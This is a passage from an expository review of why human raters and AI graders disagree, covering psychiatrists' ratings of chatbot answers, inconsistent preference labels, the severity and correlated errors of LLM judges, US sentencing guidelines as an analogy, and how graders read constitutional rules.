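Only about 27% of the variance in scores came from the answers. This share, the ICC, can be low partly because the answers are similar in quality, which leaves little real difference to detect. But the psychiatrists also differed a great deal from each other. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64. On boundaries (how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI), A averaged 3.82 and C 2.13.

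That gap helps explain the negative alpha, which can occur even if the psychiatrists didn't rank the answers in opposite orders. Alpha compares the difference between two raters' scores for the same answer with the difference between two scores drawn at random from all the scores. If A gives every answer a 4 and C gives every answer a 2, their scores always differ by two points, but two scores drawn at random are identical about half the time. Alpha is then negative, even though neither rater thinks any answer is better than another.

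Disagreement also varied with the subject. A score typically differed from the group's average by 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, and by 0.46 points for answers about ADHD. The difference is modest but probably not due to chance.

Afterwards Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. A looked first at whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed safe answers even if they offered little. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so B could fail a safe but cold answer. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know, so C gave high marks for boundaries only when the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. For boundaries, A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

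C's rule would explain why C gave 332 of the 360 answers exactly 2 for boundaries, and C was surprised that so few answers contained the reminder. A rater who had stopped paying attention might also give the same score repeatedly. Checking whether the other 28 answers were the ones with a reminder would help distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence for three coherent philosophies is weaker on the harm scales. C gave the highest scores there, averaging 4.73 for severity. Jafari and colleagues say that higher scores on these scales mean more harm, which would make C the strictest throughout. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would make C strict about disclaimers but lenient about harm. The second reading seems more likely, because under the first, C would have thought that nearly every answer risked the most severe harm.

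Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped, because one of the psychiatrists would have had to give up a defensible view of care. They may be too pessimistic about the scores. If the scale had a rule on whether an answer must include a reminder, A and C could probably have given similar scores for boundaries. They would still have disagreed about whether the reminder is good for patients, and someone would have had to settle that question before writing the scale.

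### Labels with no preference behind them

The psychiatrists had views about good care before they saw the answers, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no view until they are asked for one. They start from the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse thought these people had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

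A constructed preference is a view someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive an operation than when they hear that 10% die. Similarly, a rater who reads a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model may notice its balance one day and its evasiveness another. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one rater scored the same answer to this question 87 out of 100 one time and 54 another.

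They propose telling these cases apart by asking raters again. If a rater's second label for an identical item is unrelated to the first, the rater probably had no preference. If labels are steady until the wording changes, the wording was partly responsible for them. A settled preference should stay the same after a delay, a new wording and a change in the order of the answers, but so would a consistent misreading of the instructions.

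The evidence comes from two existing datasets. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across 281 comparisons of equivalent prompts, the same rater's two scores were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In PRISM, one rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100.

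Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such cases from PRISM and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They chose cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the numbers don't show how common either type is. The classification also depended on the content, so an inconsistent score for something as trivial as a greeting counted as a non-attitude. But a greeting's scores could also differ because PRISM's participants scored several models' replies side by side, and a plain "hi" may look worse next to a friendlier one.

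Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a reward model can learn from many constructed preferences even when people choose inconsistently. Someone who chooses A three times out of four, for example, has a weak preference for A. But the researchers object to treating a weak preference the same as no preference, and to learning from choices that depend on how a prompt is worded. They also found that more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency was not neutral noise. Part of that difference could arise because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

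An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that raters also construct their reasons after the fact. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One person had picked a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

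The experiment is a reason for caution with any explanation people give after making a choice, including those of the psychiatrists, who were interviewed after finishing all their ratings. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants could no longer see both answers, had no reason to suspect a trick, and may have forgotten unfamiliar text. Some of their explanations also fitted the answer they had really chosen.

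### The rater's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people who spend weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Unlike mood or tiredness, which can change one rater's labels for an afternoon, this strain could shift many raters' labels in the same direction. If strained raters produce a share $f$ of the labels and their probability of choosing the comforting answer is higher than usual by $\delta$, the overall probability of choosing it rises by $f\delta$. For example, if 20% of labels come from strained raters and the strain adds 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by three points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this increase.

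Those numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but no data from raters. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who compare chatbot answers. The audit would test whether raters' preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. Testing one prediction, that raters prefer comforting answers more as their exposure grows, would require records of each rater's work that only the companies have.

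### Would the same rater choose the same answer again?

Of the three components of disagreement that researchers measured in judges, severity is the easiest to find in raters when they give scores. It appears in the psychiatrists' averages and in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where people who scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5 had averages ranging from 2.30 to 3.65. Severity largely disappears when raters choose between two answers, because a strict rater who takes a point off both still prefers the same one. Raters still differ in other habits, such as how often they declare a tie. When the same project used pairs, individual raters' share of ties ranged from zero to 26%.

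Personal patterns are harder to measure. Some raters seem to prefer long answers and others short ones, and the psychiatrists disagreed far more about boundaries than about most other qualities. But as with judges, separating such patterns from occasion noise requires the same rater to judge the same item more than once, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that such repeats are rare in widely used preference data.

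*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how often people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, but the sample was small, and a larger one could plausibly give anything from about 57% to 79%. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though that difference could be chance. Some of the changed judgments may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

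Still, 68% is low enough to change how one reads agreement between raters. If a rater picks their usual favourite with probability $p$, the chance of choosing the same answer twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With $p$ at 0.8, this comes to 68%. Two raters with identical leanings would also agree 68% of the time, because each would choose against the shared favourite one time in five. Agreement of around 70%, the usual figure since 2022, could therefore come either from people who have no lasting differences or from people who never change their minds but want different things.

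People may be more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again, in reverse order, after a long delay. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. However, people who are consistent in judging similarity may not be as consistent about which answer they prefer.

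## Are AI graders more consistent than people?

When people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, they made the same choice 68% of the time. Unlike a person, an AI grader doesn't remember earlier requests, so a researcher can give it the same case fifty times in an afternoon, and can give every case to every grader. This lets the researcher separate severity, personal pattern and occasion noise, which was not possible with the 1981 survey of judges.

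### The same essays, up to 219 points apart

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, using the exam's scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model marked every essay three times. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The human scores are only a rough reference point because they came from websites that correct practice essays and don't record who marked what.

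Llama 3.3, the only lenient grader, averaged 30 points above the human scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, averaged 189 points below them, so the two were 219 points apart on the same essays. Yet they correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all twelve graders fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation depends only on whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If one grader gives three essays 400, 600 and 800 points and another gives them 200, 400 and 600, the correlation is 1. A developer who chooses a grader by its correlation with human scores therefore can't tell from that number how harshly it grades.

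Severity matters most when a score decides something. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays to estimate how far Nova Lite scored below humans on average, and raised its other scores by that amount. Such failures fell to 10% of essays, but another 16% now passed despite failing human scores, so about a quarter of the decisions still differed from the human ones.

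Sunkavalli used generalizability theory to find out where the remaining disagreement came from. This method from educational testing splits the variance in scores, much as the survey of federal judges did. Each grader marked each essay three times, so occasion noise has its own row in the table. The last column is calculated from the variances.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total | Share of disagreement |
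|---|---|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 14,552 | 60.2% | – |
| Severity | 4,048 | 16.7% | 42% |
| Personal pattern | 3,716 | 15.4% | 39% |
| Occasion noise | 1,877 | 7.8% | 19% |

Severity accounted for 38% of the disagreement in the survey of judges, surprisingly close to the 42% here. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, one AI grader marking the same essay twice would give scores about 49 points apart on average, while two different graders would be about 111 points apart. Averaging repeated scores from each grader would narrow the gap between graders no further than about 99 points, however many repeats were used.

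Trained people can differ much less in severity than AI graders do. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English school essays, each marked by two trained raters whose averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale. The highest and lowest averages among eleven AI graders differed by 15% to 33% of the scale. The widest gap among eleven graders tends to exceed the gap between two, but the AI graders' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large when measured by standard deviation.

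A project that uses one AI grader for everything applies the same severity to every answer. Unlike an asylum seeker's case, an answer's result doesn't depend on who is assigned to judge it. But this consistency lasts only until the model changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models.

| Change of grader | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
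| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores drop by 133 points even if its students had written the same essays. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is partly sensitive to severity, clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would shift while agreement with people stayed the same. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the shifts, but the smallest needed about 100 essays. The older version isn't always available for this comparison, and Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

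### Asking the same question fifty times

Occasion noise makes up the smallest share of the disagreement in Sunkavalli's audit, but it can still decide close cases. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models 29 questions, each with two good answers, and asked 50 times which answer was better. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts went against its own majority, though the rate was well below that for most questions. Each model was unanimous on at least eight of the 29, but on another eight, more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority. At these rates, two runs of the same model would give the same verdict roughly four times in five.

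Both models also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation between repeated runs was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These are small, inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

There is less evidence on recent models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested several AI graders on nine datasets that people had already labelled. In a spot check, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items, or 87%, but with so few items the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 92%. Perplexity's Decider, which returns a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation, gave identical verdicts on every repeated item in two runs a few minutes apart.

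Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, removes much of the variation between runs. At temperature zero, the share of verdicts against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In Sunkavalli's audit, the temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of a grader's variation between runs, while the grader's severity hardly changed.

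So AI graders probably have less occasion noise than people, although the 68% figure for people comes from a different task, with three days between judgments. At temperature zero, however, a repeated verdict is weak evidence of a settled judgment, much as it is when a judge recognises an old case and gives the same sentence again. A harder test is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes.

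### Changes that shouldn't matter

Yagubyan rewrote the instructions for ten of the questions without changing their meaning. The majority verdict changed in five of 20 comparisons. Some of those five changes may be due to chance, because each majority came from only 20 runs, and the majority on a close question can differ from one set of runs to the next.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested even smaller changes: adding typing errors, inserting line breaks, or replacing five words with synonyms. It checked whether a given score still represented a similarly narrow range of quality after these changes. None of the seven graders met the paper's standard of consistency on every criterion. Larger models were generally more consistent when they graded text, but not when they graded images.

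Rewording the marking guide can also change which of two graders is stricter. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the guide, about 95% of pairs of graders kept the same order of severity on the Portuguese essays, but only 78% did on the English ones. Severity also depended on the task. Llama 3.3 was lenient on the Portuguese essays, but on the English ones it scored about 19% of the scale below the trained raters. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest grader in English but only the fourth strictest in Portuguese. An offset measured on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

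The evidence on answer order is less clear. GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan attributes to answer A coming first. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, so it may have favoured its own style. Yagubyan also reports shuffling the order between runs, so if position had often decided the winner, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts should have kept changing at temperature zero, and few did. The other model chose A on 17 of the 29, which could easily be chance.

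AI graders' ratings also depend on what surrounds an answer. When several AI agents discuss a question before one of them answers, the grader may see the discussion too. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had graders rate the same answers with and without the views of six invented people. Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when all six were right and lower ones when all six were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse. These opposite effects could cancel out in an average, so a project that reported only the average could miss them.

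These reactions resemble the personal patterns of judges, except that nobody would defend them as a view about good answers.

### When a reliability figure describes the answers

Like the psychiatrists' low figures, the intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77 depend partly on what was being judged. Yagubyan deliberately used answers of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Across both graders, differences between questions accounted for about 55% of the variance in scores, and repeated runs for the other 45%. If those differences had been twice as large and the graders just as noisy, the questions' share would have been 83%.

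Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how far this can go with a statistic called KR-20. It is tempting because it needs only one round of grading and no correct labels. It applies when a grader checks each answer against $K$ yes-or-no criteria:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the answers' total scores. The result is high when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others. In this invented example, a grader that makes no mistakes checks two sets of four answers for two facts.

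| Answer | Set 1, fact A | Set 1, fact B | Set 2, fact A | Set 2, fact B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Third | no | no | no | yes |
| Fourth | no | no | no | no |

Each fact appears in half of the answers, so the sum in the formula is 0.5 for both sets. A perfect grader's totals for Set 1 are 2, 2, 0 and 0, with a variance of 1, which gives a KR-20 of 1, the highest possible value. The same grader's totals for Set 2 are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.5, which gives a KR-20 of 0.

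Zhu found the same problem with a real grader. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists, and Zhu had built the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was almost the same for the grader's verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231), even though the grader was wrong on 4.7% of items. Nearly all the mistakes were too generous. The grader gave credit for 10.4% of the facts that were missing, such as an expansion valve that an explanation of refrigerators hadn't mentioned, but overlooked only 0.1% of the facts that were present. In Zhu's simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied.

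Zhu therefore objects to Choi and colleagues' rule that a model is fundamentally unfit to grade if a related reliability figure falls below 0.7. Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. When the graders judged whether replies in a conversation were understandable, all seven scored between 0.34 and 0.53, though most of them passed comfortably on other criteria. It seems more likely that this criterion or the replies gave the graders few differences to find than that every model was unfit. Learning about the grader itself requires comparing it with trusted labels or varying something about the grading, such as the wording of the instructions.

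### Does agreement mean accuracy?

A grader can be consistent and still be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Guerra and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero, which removes most variation between runs. The models gave known correct answers one of the top two ratings only 73.3% of the time. That rose to 97.5% when they had the correct answer to refer to.

Stronger graders do better, and they agree with each other very often. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether chatbots help researchers who want to fabricate data, hide a conflict of interest or break other research rules. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 marked each response as a refusal or as help, and three people independently marked about 1,000 of the same responses. In the table, the agreement between people is an average over the three pairs of people, and the figure for "Covert"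 requests is calculated from how often all three agreed.

| | AI graders with each other | GPT-5.5 with human majority | Claude Opus 4.7 with human majority | Two people with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 96.3% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 92% |
| "Covert" requests | 92.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% | 85% |

Overall, each AI grader matched the human majority about as often as two people matched each other. On "covert" requests, the AI graders still agreed with each other 92.4% of the time, but with the human majority only about 77%. In one such request, a researcher whose experiment had stopped early asked how to write it up so that the unfinished run wouldn't weaken the story.

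Fischman's arithmetic for pairs of judges shows how often both graders disagreed with the human majority on the same response. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the majority on 22.3% of these responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 23.4%, but they disagreed with each other on only 7.6%. Both must therefore have disagreed with the majority on about 19% of the responses, compared with about 5% if their disagreements had been independent. The 19% is approximate because people checked only about 200 of the roughly 4,000 "Covert" responses.

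The human majority may be wrong in some of these cases. The three people were split on 23% of the "Covert" responses. But, as in Fischman's imaginary court, the two AI graders' agreement doesn't show that they are right.

### Wrong in the same places

Other recent studies find the same overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each grader picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, two graders would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs, but they were both wrong nearly eight times as often. When one grader was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical errors.

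Using models from different companies didn't help much. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between Google's Gemini models. Smaller open models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, but the smaller models also made far more errors.

Mistakes in the reference labels could explain part of this. When a label is wrong, good graders all seem to make the same error. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the graders were otherwise independent, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.3. The same 3% would produce the 0.07 correlation between leading and smaller models. That leaves much of the 0.56 unexplained, but the part caused by wrong labels isn't evidence that the graders share the same weaknesses. On a second dataset, about which answers are safer,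 the three leading graders matched the labels only 71% of the time and the correlation rose to 0.60. The graders may simply share a standard of safety that differs from the raters'.

Different kinds of AI graders can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only probabilities. They took the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident and checked how three conventional AI graders had judged the same items. The conventional graders gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with an expected 50.3% based on how often each grader gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the AI graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

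"Wrong" here means different from the human label. Several people's ratings were available for 72 of the confident errors, and in 62 of those cases the people had disagreed with each other. Many of the shared errors are therefore on items that people rate differently, though the graders also made the same errors on some items where the raters were unanimous.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI graders from seven model families, most of them since replaced by newer versions, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The graders judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. All nine graders were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer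 was wrong on 29 of them and right on the other 90.9%.

By a standard formula for averaging correlated labels, the nine AI graders were equivalent to about two independent ones, and to no more than 2.5 on any of the three datasets. Kohli's comparable figures for people range from 4.0 to 5.8. But the comparison is biased in people's favour. When the human majority defines the correct answer, a mistake that most people share counts as correct, so shared errors can be detected only among the AI graders.

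### A steady grader and a human panel

A steady AI grader has advantages. It doesn't tire after a thousand essays, and its users can measure its severity and correct for it, as Sunkavalli did with 100 essays. The audit, with more than 110,000 requests, cost about $460. Paying twelve people to mark 977 essays three times each would cost far more.

Adding more AI graders also evens out some of their differences. But the twelve graders in Sunkavalli's audit averaged 88 points below the human scores, and adding similar models would probably not close that gap. People on a panel also share habits, but they are more likely to disagree when a case is doubtful, so their disagreement is a useful warning.

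If a project had asked for human review only when two AI graders disagreed, it would have sent a person about 8% of the responses to the "Covert" requests. Three people split on 23% of those responses, so at least 15 of every 100 would have gone into the data with a confident label even though people disagreed about them.

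## Do more detailed rules make graders agree?

A developer whose graders disagree can write more detailed rules, which leave less to the graders' judgment. The US Congress tried this with federal judges. Marvin Frankel, a judge who helped organise the Second Circuit experiment, had called judges' power over sentences "terrifying and intolerable" for a society that believes in the rule of law, and the experiment seemed to prove him right. In 1984 the liberal Democrat Edward Kennedy and the conservative Republican Strom Thurmond sponsored the Sentencing Reform Act, which created a commission to write binding guidelines.

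*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes the sentencing system that took effect in November 1987. A judge worked out a score for the seriousness of the offence and a category for the offender's past convictions. The two together determined which of 258 boxes in a table applied, and each box gave a range of sentences whose top was 25% above its bottom, such as 40 to 50 months. Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances, such as when the defendant had helped to prosecute somebody else, and in that case the prosecutor had to agree first.

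To see whether this worked, Anderson and colleagues compared judges in courts that assigned cases at random. In 1986–87, two typical judges' average prison sentences differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, under the guidelines, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank by a third as a percentage but only by a fifth in months, because sentences were getting longer (these figures imply that the average rose from about 29 months to about 35). Congress had also been setting high minimum sentences for many crimes, so the guidelines may not explain all of the change.

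These figures cover the sentences judges announced, not the time prisoners served. Before the guidelines, parole could reduce the difference between a long sentence and a short one, as it would have in the Second Circuit's Case 1. The gap in time served may therefore have shrunk less than the gap in announced sentences.

They are also gaps between averages, so they mainly reflect overall severity. A judge who is tough on robbers and easy on fraudsters can have an average close to other judges'. The guidelines probably reduced that kind of disagreement too, because two judges who chose the same box and stayed within its range could differ by no more than a quarter. In Case 1, sentences had ranged from three years to twenty. But judges could still disagree about the facts that determined the box.

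### The same guidelines, no longer binding

In 2005, in United States v. Booker, the Supreme Court ruled that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. Two decisions in 2007, Gall and Kimbrough, gave judges still more freedom by requiring appeal courts to defer to them even when a sentence fell outside the range, and by letting them reject the range if they disagreed with the policy behind it. The table stayed as detailed as before, so the sentences judges gave after these rulings give some idea of whether they had agreed because the guidelines were detailed or because they were binding.

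Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, describes early evidence from Ryan Scott's study of ten Boston judges. After the guidelines became advisory, the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, sentences from the court's lenient and harsh judges now differed by more than two years on average. Some judges still sentenced below the guideline range about 16% of the time, as they had before, while others increased their rate to as much as 53%.

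Boston might be unusual, so Yang studied more than 600,000 defendants from across the country, sentenced between 2000 and 2009. A defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average received an extra 2.6 months before Booker and 5.3 months after Gall and Kimbrough. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random would have differed by about 2.9 months in the first period and 6.0 in the second. The second figure is higher than the 4.9 months that Anderson and colleagues found before there were guidelines, though the two studies used different courts and methods.

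The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, also concluded in 2012 that outcomes increasingly depended on the judge. Yang considers that finding only suggestive, because the commission didn't allow for differences between judges' caseloads and included courts that may not assign cases at random. In the commission's 2010 survey of judges, 75% said that advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the earlier binding ones. Many of them presumably thought that departing from the guidelines led to better sentences.

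### Where the discretion went

A sentence also depends on decisions that other people make before the judge does. Anderson and colleagues point out that one prosecutor might bring a charge with a ten-year minimum while another brings a charge against the same defendant that leads to five years. Undercover officers can also affect the sentence through the amount of drugs they offer in a sting. Before the guidelines, a judge could make up for an unusually harsh charge. Under binding rules, two judges may give the same sentence for that charge, so a comparison of judges will show an improvement even if the sentence still depends on the prosecutor. Anderson and colleagues measured only the differences between judges. Yang looked at prosecutors and found that their use of mandatory minimums was another prominent source of disparities.

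Judges who follow the same rule can also agree on a sentence that is wrong. For instance, the law set different sentences for equal amounts of crack and powder cocaine. Every judge had to apply that distinction, so it created no disparity between them, whether or not it was fair. Critics also complained that judges could no longer consider the reputation and earnings that white-collar offenders lose when convicted. According to Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach, whom Yang cites, a recent increase in racial disparities came mainly from mandatory minimums, which leave judges little choice.

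As a senior Justice Department official in 1987, Stephen Trott urged the commission to leave judges very little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge and regretted the guidelines altogether. He wrote to the commission that "the cure is worse than the disease".

### One rule, several readings

Rules for AI models are usually much vaguer than sentencing guidelines. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. They put it in charge of an imaginary lift during an outbreak of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed not to know about the lockdown asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe, then later released them because further confinement might do more harm than good. A reader could defend either decision under the first law.

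To measure how often readings differ, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into plain rules. Five open models judged whether chatbot answers in 1,000 real conversations met each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, the models gave split verdicts in more than half of the conversations, and on two they did so in more than 85%. One of those two was about recognising people's right to equality, and the other required an answer to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

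The 85% figure includes every conversation in which even one of the five graders dissented, so two graders picked at random would have disagreed less often. If every verdict was a yes or a no, 40% of the possible pairs disagree in a four-to-one split and 60% in a three-to-two split. On the two worst rules, a pair of graders would therefore have disagreed in at least 34% of the conversations, and perhaps in half of them.

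Some of the disagreement came from how broadly each grader read a rule. Courts have long argued over whether to keep closely to a statute's words or look to its purpose, and He and colleagues wrote a "narrow" and a "broad" instruction based on these two approaches. They selected the conversations in which a grader gave opposite verdicts under the two instructions, then checked which verdict it gave with neither instruction. All five graders leaned towards broad readings on average, some more than others. But most of them read the rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly, while they read the one about existential risks to humanity broadly almost without exception. A developer who switches graders may therefore change what a rule means in practice without changing its wording.

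Graders generally agreed more when all of them were told how to read a rule. Researchers took the five rules that had divided the graders most and tried twelve reading instructions, ten of them based on maxims that courts use to interpret statutes. On all five rules, graders disagreed the most, or close to it, when they had no instruction. Many instructions increased agreement on a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit. Agreement doesn't show which instruction a developer should choose, though, because graders could all agree on one verdict under a narrow instruction and on the opposite verdict under a broad one.

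### Rewriting a rule until readers agree

He and colleagues also tried changing the rules themselves. This time the interpreters were a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which followed each of the twelve reading instructions in turn. If $p_y$ is the share of interpreters who give verdict $y$, the entropy of their verdicts is

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 when all twelve interpreters agree, about 0.41 when one dissents and 1 when they split evenly. A second model saw conversations that had divided the interpreters and wrote ten new versions of the rule. The version with the lowest entropy went into the next round, and the rounds continued until further changes made little difference. In another approach, He and colleagues trained the rewriting model, rewarding it for agreement and for staying close to the original wording. The table gives each rule, slightly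 shortened, and its average entropy over 5,000 new conversations.

| An answer must originally... | After revision, it must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain anything that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
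| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked whether the revisions changed the rules' meaning, and for each of these five, a majority saw no substantial change. Still, the first three turn a duty into a ban. A strict reader could say that a banana bread recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose slavery, but it clearly follows the revised rule because it doesn't promote slavery. The conversations were ordinary, so much of the original disagreement may have been about answers like this, to which the rule was barely relevant.

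The new wording settles those cases, but it may also change which answers pass. If a user defends slavery and the chatbot politely changes the subject, its answer passes the revised rule but arguably fails the original. He and his colleagues acknowledge that a rule that graders apply consistently may still not be what its author intended.

### When rules agree, conflict or are silent

Even clear rules don't tell a grader what to do when they conflict. Buyl and colleagues sort pairs of answers into three cases, based on a set of principles. The principles agree if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other. They conflict if one principle favours the first answer and another favours the second, as when "take an aspirin" is more immediately helpful but "see a doctor" refers the user to an expert. In the third case, no principle favours either answer. Buyl and colleagues argue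 that graders need discretion in the last two cases, though graders only have principles to weigh against each other when the principles conflict.

GPT-4o decided which answer, if any, each of 21 principles favoured in two sets of preference data about safety. The principles came from an Anthropic project on public input. They conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs of answers, and on the rest they either agreed or were all neutral. A pair counted as agreement even if only one principle favoured an answer and the other twenty were neutral.

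When the principles agreed on the better answer, human raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the raters were not departing from rules they had been given. They may have noticed something that none of the 21 principles covers, such as an answer being hard to follow. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle implied. Its own choices went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because it had also interpreted them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices went against them 9.3% and 6.9% of the time in the two datasets.

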